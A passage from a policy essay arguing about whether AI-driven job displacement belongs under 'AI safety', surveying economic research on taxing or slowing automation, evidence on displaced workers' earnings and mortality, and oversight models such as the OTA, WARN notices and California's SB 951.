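Researchers who worry mainly about human extinction have had a similar dispute. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable, when developers may have seen the danger and failed to take it seriously, and that "misuse" implies malice, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, those responsible are usually somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone for a large personal gain.

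Several people defended the word "accident" in their replies. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind safety paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger conceded this was a good point, but thought that talk of accidents leads people to ask only for more careful developers and to overlook the incentives that make them careless.

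Rob Bensinger thought the distinction between harms that an AI's developers intended and harms they didn't was sound, even if the words for it were not ideal. When another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", Bensinger objected that developers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the risk was low. He also objected that the word would draw attention to people's psychology and away from the properties of the AI.

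Steven Byrnes agreed with Krueger that some harms are neither accidents nor misuse. In his example, two countries at war, neither of them necessarily a bad actor, each use an extremely capable AI system. Both systems do what their generals want, and the fighting kills everyone. Byrnes still thought there was a fairly clear distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that doesn't. Krueger doubted even this, since the designers would hardly have intended human extinction.

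Both can be right if "intended" describes the system's behaviour but not all of its consequences. The generals intended the attacks but not the extinction. Likewise, the insurer intends its agent to answer customers in place of staff, whether or not it intends anyone to be out of work for a year. Shah's warning applies here too, since a board that faces no serious competition could still blame "structural" forces for a closure it was free to refuse.

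### Objections to widening the term

There is a good reason to give misalignment priority: a misaligned system might do permanent damage, whereas governments can still help people who have lost their jobs to AI. But a lower-priority problem can still belong to the field, just as broken wrists are part of medicine even though hospitals treat heart attacks first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument. Under their definition of AI safety, work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not.

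They give no estimate to support that suspicion, and the comparison is hard. Suppose £1 million could either reduce by one in 100,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, or halve the time that 300 dismissed staff spend out of work. The first option would save ten lives on average. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and people disagree about how to weigh deaths against unemployment.

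*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) replies that economic damage can build up into a catastrophe. This reply depends on the arguments for gradual disempowerment, which are disputed. It also gives no reason to care about the more likely case, in which job displacement stays well short of catastrophe.

A wider term could also draw attention away from the worst risks. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the broad term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make their concerns seem more legitimate. Others then used it for unrelated problems, and "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to counter this broader use. Funders could set aside money for catastrophic risks without excluding everything else from the field.

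*Displacement is a matter for elected governments.* Labour policy already deals with unemployment, and voters can change that policy. Even Hazra and colleagues, who want AI researchers to take displacement seriously, look mostly to governments for unemployment insurance, social safety nets and retraining. Elected governments should make these decisions, but that doesn't rule out treating displacement as a safety matter. Governments also regulate the safety of aircraft and medicines.

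Labour ministries may also need help from people who understand AI. A developer can know what its next model will be able to do months before payroll data show its effect on jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that slower progress would give workers and policymakers more time to adapt. Early warning from developers could give them some of that time even if progress did not slow.

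A technology that does far more good than harm should not be called unsafe. Container shipping made the world richer, and it would be odd to call it unsafe because it led to the closure of Manhattan's docks. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* adds the concern that people who talk about safety often refuse risks even when the benefits are clearly larger.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept all of this, because their definition is for classifying research, not for judging products. Doctors study the side effects of good medicines to make the medicines less harmful, not necessarily to ban them. Similarly, someone can call displacement a harm worth reducing without calling the insurer's agent unsafe.

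The objection is a bigger problem for the York definition, because that definition requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable. A patient who takes a medicine usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, but when the call centre closes, the insurer and its customers benefit while the staff bear the loss. A large total gain therefore does not show that the risk was acceptable to the staff.

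*Developers have no mandate to decide which jobs survive.* Nobody elected them, and a developer that sold its agent to banks but refused to sell it to insurers would be making employment policy in private. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue more generally in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that when people treat AI risk as a property of the model, responsibility passes to the companies and their technical experts, and questions of rights, accountability and remedy get less attention. Adding job displacement to company safety policies could make that worse.

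This is a strong objection to letting developers choose which occupations to protect. It is a much weaker objection to asking them to publish what they know about likely job losses, because others would still make the choice. Developers also already influence employment when they decide which tasks to train a model to do.

*A wider term blurs responsibility.* Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects people from physical harm at work. Making that agency also responsible for discrimination, carbon emissions and retraining laid-off workers would overload it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that different problems need different names.

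Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said that AI safety work had always used a broad definition and that its critics were trying to narrow it. Her reply answers the objection that the broad definition is new, but not the objection that it makes the term cover too much. As a partial remedy, Fearnley and Habli suggest that developers state exactly which harms they have considered, how they have reduced them and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

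A narrow definition of AI safety can also obscure responsibility. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only preventing future catastrophes, developers can advertise their commitment to it while resisting rules on the harm their products do now. Albergotti's comparison works because American workers have other agencies for discrimination and retraining. It supports giving job displacement to a separate body if that body exists and has the money to act. Albergotti himself warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) that focusing on extinction could lead people to miss economic destabilisation.

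### The word and the duty to act

Classifying job losses caused by AI as a safety issue does not in itself give any organisation the legal duty, budget or authority to address them. If a minister announced this classification, an insurer could still close its call centre the next day. Its duties to consult staff and give notice would not change, and the AI's developer would have no new duties. The government's AI safety institute could study the closure, but it could not raise unemployment benefits or make the insurer pay for retraining.

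When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it listed future societal harms among the institute's concerns. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported concern that a narrower approach could leave out ethical problems such as bias. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* said the name was not worth arguing about and that what such institutes work on mattered more. The center's priorities for the American institute were misuse and technical risks, which would leave out displacement under either name.

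The label does affect research more directly. If funders and conferences adopted the broad definition, labour economists could apply for AI safety grants and present their results beside work on misalignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and want governments to consult experts on social harms when they discuss AI safety. An economist in those meetings might ask for employment forecasts that nobody else had thought to request.

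Calling displacement a safety risk would have no legal effect under a fixed list of harms like California's. Under looser wording, such as the EU AI Act's, a regulator or court could more easily include displacement if it were already accepted as a safety risk.

Calling these harms "AI safety" can also make them harder to address. A labour ministry might leave the problem to a safety institute that has no power over benefits or redundancy pay. Krueger's later post describes how the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used this to dismiss widely held concerns, including about unemployment. A proposal for longer notice periods might therefore win more votes if it is presented as ordinary labour law.

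## When is there a case for slowing or taxing a technology that works?

Most economists don't think a lost job is in itself a reason to slow or tax the technology that replaced it. Suppose call-centre pay falls from £15 an hour to £12 because employers could use an AI agent instead. Someone who works 1,000 hours loses £3,000, and the employer or its customers gain the same £3,000. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, a loss that reaches people only through prices or wages. It transfers money without destroying anything, unlike a factory's pollution, which kills fish and benefits nobody by doing so. The usual advice is therefore to let the technology spread and share out the gains.

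Costinot and Werning (2022) show in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the best tax on robots is zero if a government can pay each loser exactly the right amount, or tax each kind of labour at its own rate. Unlike the compensation test, this argument requires a government that can actually arrange the payments.

Real governments can't be that precise. They know what people earn, but not whose skills a machine has made less valuable, so two people with the same income generally pay the same tax. Workers can rarely insure against the automation of their occupation, and few banks will lend to an unemployed clerk whose pay might recover in five years. When compensation, insurance and loans all fall short, a government could reduce the damage from a change in wages by slowing the technology.

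### What losing a long-held job costs

The damage can be large and last for years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) used official earnings records for 5% of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986 to study people who left a firm between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. To separate layoffs from ordinary resignations, the paper looked at firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. It used the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs to estimate what the leavers would otherwise have earned.

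Six years later, the displaced workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Factory workers who found another job in the same narrow industry still lost 20%, and those who left manufacturing lost 38%. People who left firms that had not shrunk as much recovered within three to five years.

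Pennsylvania had a severe recession in those years. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the losses would have been 30% smaller if the job market across the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's. They left out anyone with no earnings in a calendar year, including some of the worst cases. The study covers people who lost long-held jobs for any reason, so it provides little evidence about young people whom firms never hired.

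Workers who lose their jobs may still earn less after they find new ones. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. These workers' earnings stayed low mainly because their hourly pay had dropped and was slow to recover.

Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to national death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50–100% higher than expected. If three in every 1,000 would normally have died that year, between 4.5 and six did. Twenty years later the death rate was still 10–15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years sooner. The effect was small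 for men close to retirement.

Firms may dismiss their least healthy workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left, and found consistent results. They acknowledge that the recession may have made the effect larger than usual. European evidence is mixed. A Swedish study found extra deaths for up to four years after job loss, while a Finnish one found none. British dockers, whose jobs had statutory protection for years, did not die sooner than similar men. The harm probably depends a good deal on the support people have after losing their jobs.

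### A small tax to narrow pay gaps

Costinot and Werning's case for taxing machines is that it can make redistribution easier. Suppose an engineer could earn a clerk's income by working one day a week. If the government gives generous support to people on that income, the engineer has a reason to work less and claim the support. A smaller pay gap weakens that incentive, so the government can give the clerk more. If robots widen the gap, a tax on robots helps to narrow it.

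Costinot and Werning turn this into a formula for the best tax rate, *t*. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

t ≈ the sum, over all pay levels, of τ × (x ÷ M) × ε ÷ (1 + ε) × g

Here τ is the income tax rate on an extra pound of earnings, x is the total earnings of people at that pay level, and M is total spending on the machines. The term ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. The last term, g, is the percentage by which the pay gap at that level widens when the number of machines rises by 1%.

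For American robots, total earnings were about 245 times spending on robots, ε was 0.5, and g averaged about 0.005. With an illustrative tax rate of 10% at every pay level, the formula gives 0.10 × 245 × ⅓ × 0.005, or about 4%. Costinot and Werning let these quantities vary across pay levels and got 4.28%. Other assumptions gave rates from 3.8% to 6.4%. The published version of their paper has lower rates, from 1% to 3.7%, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). They also found that, in a simple model economy, the best rate falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises, because each extra machine adds less to inequality.

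The rates are low partly because the income tax does most of the redistribution. In one simulation, Costinot and Werning assumed that the government could not change its income tax and cared only about the poorest. The best tax on machines then rose to 126%, but reforming the income tax would have done far more good.

The formula assumes that the harm consists of wider pay gaps and that people find work without delay. If a machine cut everyone's pay by the same percentage, g and the tax would both be zero, however large the loss. The formula therefore leaves out much of what Jacobson and colleagues measured.

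*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) cites evidence that AI reduces wage inequality, whereas earlier automation increased it. If AI does reduce inequality, g is negative, and Costinot and Werning's formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax. In the 2026 paper's model, however, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

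### Slowing automation when people cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. Suppose a machine lowers a bookkeeper's pay now but raises pay in other jobs, which the bookkeeper will take several years to move into. A firm might value £1 in five years at 85p today, while a bookkeeper with rent to pay and no savings might value it at only 50p. The bookkeeper would borrow against future pay, but no bank will lend the money.

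In symbols, write u′ for the benefit a person gets from one more pound, A for workers in the automated occupation and N for everyone else. When the A workers have reached their borrowing limit:

u′(A, later) ÷ u′(A, now) < u′(N, later) ÷ u′(N, now)

Firms decide how fast to automate using market interest rates, which don't reflect how much displaced workers who can't borrow need money in the early years. Firms therefore give those years too little weight and automate too fast. Slowing automation works a bit like the loan these workers can't get, because it gives them more income now and less later. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a tax on automation, combined with measures that influence how workers change jobs, can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

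They then simulated the policy in a more detailed model of the American economy. Under the best policy, automation took 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The tax started at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and fell to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gained the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, but this version of the policy did leave some people worse off: other workers lost 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. To help displaced workers as much with wage supplements, the government would have to pay each of them about $20,000.

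The argument depends on people changing jobs slowly, being unable to borrow enough, and expecting their pay to recover. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. But recent graduates who can't get a first job usually have few savings, so the borrowing limit may well apply to them.

The assumption that workers' incomes will recover is less secure. If AI soon takes over their next jobs too, they will have no higher future income to borrow against. Beraja and Zorzi's reason for delay would then no longer apply, just when the harm was most serious. A government might still want to slow AI down, but it would have to justify this on grounds of fairness or wider risks.

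### A tax that ends when exposed workers retire

A 50-year-old claims handler may find it very hard to become an electrician, while a student can still choose a different career. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models this difference. In the model, people choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and keep it until they retire. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive.

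"Should Robots Be Taxed?" finds that the best robot tax is above zero while anyone who chose their occupation before the policy began is still working, and zero after that. In the paper's 2020 revision, the rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. The tax helps older routine workers who can no longer switch occupations. Promising the same help to future routine workers would give young people less reason to learn other skills.

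This plan works only if governments keep to it. In the 2030s a new group of routine workers will be stuck in their occupations, and governments will be tempted to extend the tax to help them. If students expect an extension, the planned end of the tax will influence their choices less.

The assumption about older workers fits AI better than the assumption about students. Someone who chose programming in 2021 had good reason to think it was a safe, non-routine career. But in the American payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen among the youngest workers while growing overall. If nobody can tell which skills will stay valuable, young people can't avoid the exposed jobs, and it is unclear when the tax should end.

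### How much delay is worth it?

The pace of adoption affects the balance of gains and losses. In an invented example, an AI agent could replace 50,000 claims handlers who earn £28,000 each, saving employers £1 billion a year after paying for the agent. About 2,000 of the handlers retire each year anyway, so spreading the cuts over more years means fewer dismissals.

A handler who spends a year out of work and then earns 25% less for ten years loses about £100,000. Suppose the loss falls to £60,000 if employers spread the job cuts over five years, and to £40,000 if they spread them over fifteen, because fewer people are competing for each vacancy. The table adds up the results over 30 years, ignoring interest.

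| Adoption spread over | Savings | People dismissed | Loss per person | Total loss to workers | Savings minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £29.5 billion | 48,000 | £100,000 | £4.8 billion | £24.7 billion |
| 5 years | £27.5 billion | 40,000 | £60,000 | £2.4 billion | £25.1 billion |
| 15 years | £22.5 billion | 20,000 | £40,000 | £0.8 billion | £21.7 billion |

Taking five years instead of one gives up £2 billion of savings but spares workers £2.4 billion in losses. Taking fifteen years gives up another £5 billion and spares workers only £1.6 billion more. In this example, a short delay is slightly better than none, and a long delay is much worse than either.

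The short delay helps only if slower cuts reduce each person's loss. If each dismissed worker lost £100,000 however quickly the cuts came, the fastest adoption would be best. The case for delay is stronger for a technology that saves less. If the agent saved only £500 million a year, the balances would be about £10.0 billion for one year, £11.4 billion for five and £10.5 billion for fifteen, so even fifteen years would beat one. Delay also looks better to anyone who thinks a pound matters more to a dismissed handler than to an insurer's shareholders. If losses to workers count double, five years beats one by £2.8 billion.

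### When displaced workers stop spending

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that rapid automation could hurt the firms themselves, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear most of the sales lost when that worker spends less. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them, as in the earlier example of a thousand firms closing their call centres.

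In their model, each automated job costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With N equal firms, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. A tax equal to the rest, ℓ(1 − 1/N), corrects this.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. For a claims handler earning £28,000, those values give a loss of £9,800 in sales and, with ten insurers, a tax of £8,820 per job. But they assume that the claims handler spends half of every pound on insurance, which is unrealistic. If the share is 2%, the tax falls to about £350.

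The effect would be larger across the whole economy, where displaced workers' spending matters to every industry, but the spending of the people who gain would matter too. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption and find that the problem does not disappear. But the size of the tax depends heavily on how much displaced people earn afterwards and where the savings go, and neither is known yet for AI.

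Their tax would also reduce firms' incentive to automate. A universal basic income would raise living standards but leave that incentive unchanged. A voluntary agreement to limit automation would not hold, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

### If most income no longer comes from work

The case for taxing machines to protect wages weakens if few people still earn wages. In a model by Rebelo and colleagues where the tax system pays everyone a lump sum, taxing robots is worthwhile only while automation is partial. Once machines do all the routine work, a tax that doesn't reverse the automation can't raise routine workers' pay.

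Governments would then need to raise more money from capital, meaning profits and other income from ownership. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 40% and income from capital at 20%. If labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 20%, tax revenue falls from 32% of national income to 24%. The economy would have to grow by a third for the government to collect as much as before.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled a much milder shift in the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger. But if public services grow in line with what people want, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of value added, mainly because governments tax capital less than labour. If governments instead hold public services at their current level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. That improvement can disappear if foreigners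 own the new capital, since much of its income then goes abroad.

This weakens the standard advice to let a technology spread and compensate people later. Growth may bring more revenue, but a government that is short of money for hospitals may not spend it on clerks who lose their jobs. A country that plans to rely on compensation should probably decide how to tax AI profits before it needs the money.

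### What to tax, and what a tax would cost

A tax on AI must define what it covers. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, found robots hard to define and concluded that taxing them amounts to raising corporate tax. AI is even harder to define for this purpose, because one insurer can use a model to help its staff while another uses the same model to replace them.

*Position* (2026) recommends taxing use instead, by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It argues that tokens are easy to audit and that taxing them would harm innovation less than taxing computing operations. But a token tax would charge a doctor who checks a diagnosis at the same rate as an insurer that closes its call centre. It would also be harder to collect from firms that run downloaded models on their own computers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to match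 each tax to a particular harm, which is more precise but requires more definitions.

Foreign competition limits what one country can do. If Britain taxed AI agents and its neighbours didn't, insurers could move their claims work abroad, and their British staff would lose their jobs anyway. Britain could tax AI services sold to British customers wherever the computers are, but its exporters would still face untaxed rivals in other markets. The problem is smaller for work that has to be done locally, such as hospital care.

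Delay can also harm people outside the industry. If AI makes medical care cheaper or better, slowing it down could lead to more deaths. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *When robots proliferate should protectionism prevail* stresses that Costinot and Werning support a modest tax on using a technology, not on inventing it. The distinction helps, but a heavy tax on use would still make invention less profitable.

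Governments could begin by removing tax advantages that encourage automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes favour capital over labour, which pushes firms to automate tasks where machines barely improve productivity. They estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02%. More modest reforms would raise it by 1.14–1.96%, and adding a tax on automation could then improve efficiency further. Beraja and Zorzi report that South Korea has reduced its tax credit for investment in automation.

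Cutting taxes on employment would avoid the problem of defining AI, and it would make workers in the country cheaper to employ without making AI more expensive. It would also reduce revenue from labour taxes, which European governments rely on heavily, so they would have to raise the money elsewhere.

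## What would oversight of a technology that works look like?

A tax on AI raises its price for every buyer, including those who cut no jobs. Oversight can be more selective because officials can examine a particular use, estimate who will lose from it, and intervene if the losses are worse than expected. Regulators in several fields already oversee products this way for their effects in normal use.

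### Medicines, motorways and cars

A medicine can hurt people at the prescribed dose. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects even when the capsules are pure and the patient follows the instructions. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its side effects. For isotretinoin, the FDA also requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant.

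Environmental law covers routine operation too. A motorway brings noise and exhaust fumes even when it works as planned, so a US federal agency must study such effects before it approves or pays for a major project. A coal-fired power station emits sulphur dioxide in normal operation, and its operator must measure the gas and keep it within a limit.

Carmakers have separate standards for faults and for normal functioning. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers the "intended functionality", meaning cases where nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun.

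| Field | What triggers scrutiny | Who must show what | What the authorities can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | A company wants to sell one | The company must show that it is safe and effective | Refusal, warnings, restricted prescribing, more studies, withdrawal |
| Environmental review (US) | A federal agency plans or approves a major project | The agency must show that it has studied the effects | A court can halt the project until the study is adequate |
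| Emission limits | A plant operates | The operator must show that it is within the limit | Fines, cleaner equipment, closure |
| Car standards | A carmaker designs a system | The carmaker must show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing under the standards themselves, but vehicle regulators can order recalls |

Despite its title, "Safety of the intended functionality," ISO 21448 covers harms that the repair test classifies as malfunction. If a car hits a pedestrian its camera missed, for example, a better camera would have detected the pedestrian. The standard usefully widens what counts as a fault, but it doesn't address products that cause harm by working as intended.

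Safety engineering, the general discipline behind such standards, goes further. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI developers wrongly treat a system as safe if it does what its makers intended, whereas safety engineers also look for harm that the intent itself may cause. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A similar rule for the invented insurer could let its AI agent take over the calls, but not so fast that the dismissed staff cannot find other work.

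The drug approval model would be hard to copy. An employer would have to prove that closing a call centre does more good than harm, and it couldn't first run a randomised trial on half the town. Environmental review is easier to copy but weak, because an agency can predict serious damage and still go ahead. It also has a gap for harms like lost jobs, because the federal rules in force for decades didn't require a study for economic or social effects alone. Emission limits are a better guide. A plant's operator has to keep measuring emissions against a limit everyone knows in advance, but doesn't have to prove beforehand that the plant is harmless.

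### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a public body that studied the side effects of technologies in general, though it could not order anyone to act. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Its duties included working out cause and effect "where possible", as the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* notes. It had about 200 staff and produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in 23 years. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* adds that each full assessment went through peer review and gave Congress several policies to choose from.

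*Technology and Structural Unemployment: Reemploying Displaced Adults* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, dealt with workers who had lost their jobs. A government survey had recently found that between 1979 and 1984, 5.1 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and that only 60% of them were back at work by January 1984. The report concentrated on getting people into new jobs rather than on slowing the adoption of new technology. It gave technological change and foreign trade a chapter each, and the other chapters covered federal programmes for displaced workers, adult education, and homemakers who had to find paid work.

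The National Academies reported a year later that workers who got several months' notice of a permanent layoff tended to spend less time unemployed. In 1988 Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. That law is now the basis for most American attempts to track job losses from AI.

Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995. Republican leaders had promised a smaller government, and the party's Senate policy committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties, as *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records. The Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) calls the saving largely symbolic. Some members also suspected the office of bias, or of hostility to programmes they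 supported, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* considers this a minor reason. The office had supporters and opponents in both parties, and several votes on saving it were close.

Part of the work later moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In a history written for the Congressional Research Service, Sargent counts 16 technology assessments by the GAO from 2002 to 2019, before Congress had it create a larger unit. An agency that only gives advice is cheap to run, but it is also easy to abolish because nobody outside Congress depends on its decisions.

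### Four stages for AI

An equivalent for AI could combine the OTA's studies with the limits and measurements of pollution law. It would have four stages:

1. Before a large deployment, the employer estimates who will lose from it and how.
2. Officials then watch a few indicators, such as hiring by age and occupation, wages and local tax revenue.
3. The employer and officials agree in advance on the levels that would call for action.
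4. If an indicator passes its level, a public body can require longer notice, slower cuts or payment.

The deployer has to make the estimate because only it knows its plans, but it shouldn't be the only judge. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI and leave society-wide risks to others. It also recommends bringing in outside experts, since firms lack independence and their routines can filter out bad news. A public body could check each estimate against past closures and add the estimates together to get totals that no single employer sees.

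Suppose the insurer must file its estimate six months before it closes the call centre. It lists 300 jobs paying £30,000 each, with 200 of the staff living in one town. The centre used to hire 40 school-leavers and graduates a year and will now hire none. The insurer plans to dismiss 150 people in January and the other 150 in July. The public body checks these plans against earlier closures and agrees the following levels with the insurer. In June, it compares those levels with what has happened to the first group and the town.

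| Indicator | Expected | Level that calls for action | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed staff back at work | 60% | Below 50% | 40% |
| Their new pay as a share of the old | 85% | Below 75% | 84% |
| Hiring of under-25s for office jobs, compared with similar towns | 10% lower | More than 20% lower | 23% lower |
| The council's tax revenue | 1% lower | More than 3% lower | 1% lower |

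People who found work are earning about what the insurer predicted, so the problem is a shortage of jobs rather than poor pay. Of the first 150 people dismissed, 90 are still looking for work. If the July cuts go ahead, another 150 will compete with them for the same vacancies.

The public body could postpone the July cuts by six months, which would cost the insurer £2.25 million in wages. It could also make the insurer pay the 90 people half of their old wages for up to six months, which would cost at most £675,000. Doing both would cost about £2.9 million once, compared with a saving of £7 million a year. The delay would protect staff who still have jobs, and the payments would support those who have already lost their income. The rules should also cap the delay and the payments in advance so that the insurer can plan.

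Neither measure helps the 40 young people a year whom the centre would have hired. They have no employer to give them notice, and nobody knows who they are. The public body could report the drop in hiring and direct training money to the town, but it could hardly order the insurer to recruit people for work that no longer exists. This limit is serious because reduced hiring explains the gap among young workers in the American payroll data.

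Levels like these work best for large groups. If the true chance of being back at work by June were 50%, a group of 150 would have 60 or fewer successes only about once in a hundred times, while a group of 20 would have eight or fewer one time in four. Officials would therefore have to pool small employers by occupation or region to avoid often acting on results that were just bad luck.

### Layoff notices that mention AI

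No American state has all four stages, but three have begun to collect information from employers. In 2025, New York began requiring businesses to disclose in layoff notices whether AI or automation played a part. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after the change. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that covers layoff notices and AI in hiring, and it took effect in October.

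California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires the most detail. It applies to layoffs that AI or other automation causes "in whole or in substantial part". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must list the jobs, their locations, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state must publish a summary every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the start date, but the text sets no start date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed.

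The notice rules cover workplaces with at least 75 staff that dismiss 50 or more within 30 days, or that close or move away. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves these thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. If the invented insurer's centre were in California, the insurer would have to report closing it. But if it kept the centre open with a smaller staff and dismissed 45 people every five weeks, it would never reach 50 in 30 days. Federal law adds together some layoffs within 90 days, but it does not require employers to mention AI.

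Earlier versions of SB 951 would have required more of employers. According to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the bill at first required 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 people or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would also have had to let displaced workers bid first for other positions. Later drafts still required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law replaces that duty with a state report on hiring, due by January 2028, which may recommend such a notice.

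Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The state's own costs looked small. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated them at $1.8 million to set up an earlier, broader version and at least $400,000 a year to run it.

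Newsom signed three other workplace AI laws that day. One requires a person to check any dismissal that rests mainly on an automated system's judgement, and the other two restrict surveillance. These three laws deal with software that judges workers wrongly or watches them too closely, and only SB 951 deals with software that does their jobs well. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, describes the laws as part of a larger package that unions had made a test of whether to support him as a presidential candidate.

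### Proposals in Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI every quarter. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting* adds that the reports would also cover positions left unfilled because of AI, new hiring, and retraining. Counting unfilled positions would begin to cover the young people whom layoff notices miss.

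The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require employers to disclose its role in mass layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act under which employers would estimate, in good faith, what percentage of the job losses AI caused. They would also explain what they had done to retrain people before the layoffs.

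Warner's later bill comes closest to the four stages. Under the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), a national board of employers, labour representatives and officials would assess AI's effects on work every year and identify the occupations and places most likely to change. The Labor Department would decide whom to help first using unemployment claims, wage records, entry-level hiring and regional job losses. A charge tied to AI infrastructure would provide the money. But the board could only advise, and could not delay a closure or make an employer pay. Supporters quoted in Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say his bill would also make the industry pay for a fund for workers.

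| Proposal | Stage it would help with | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
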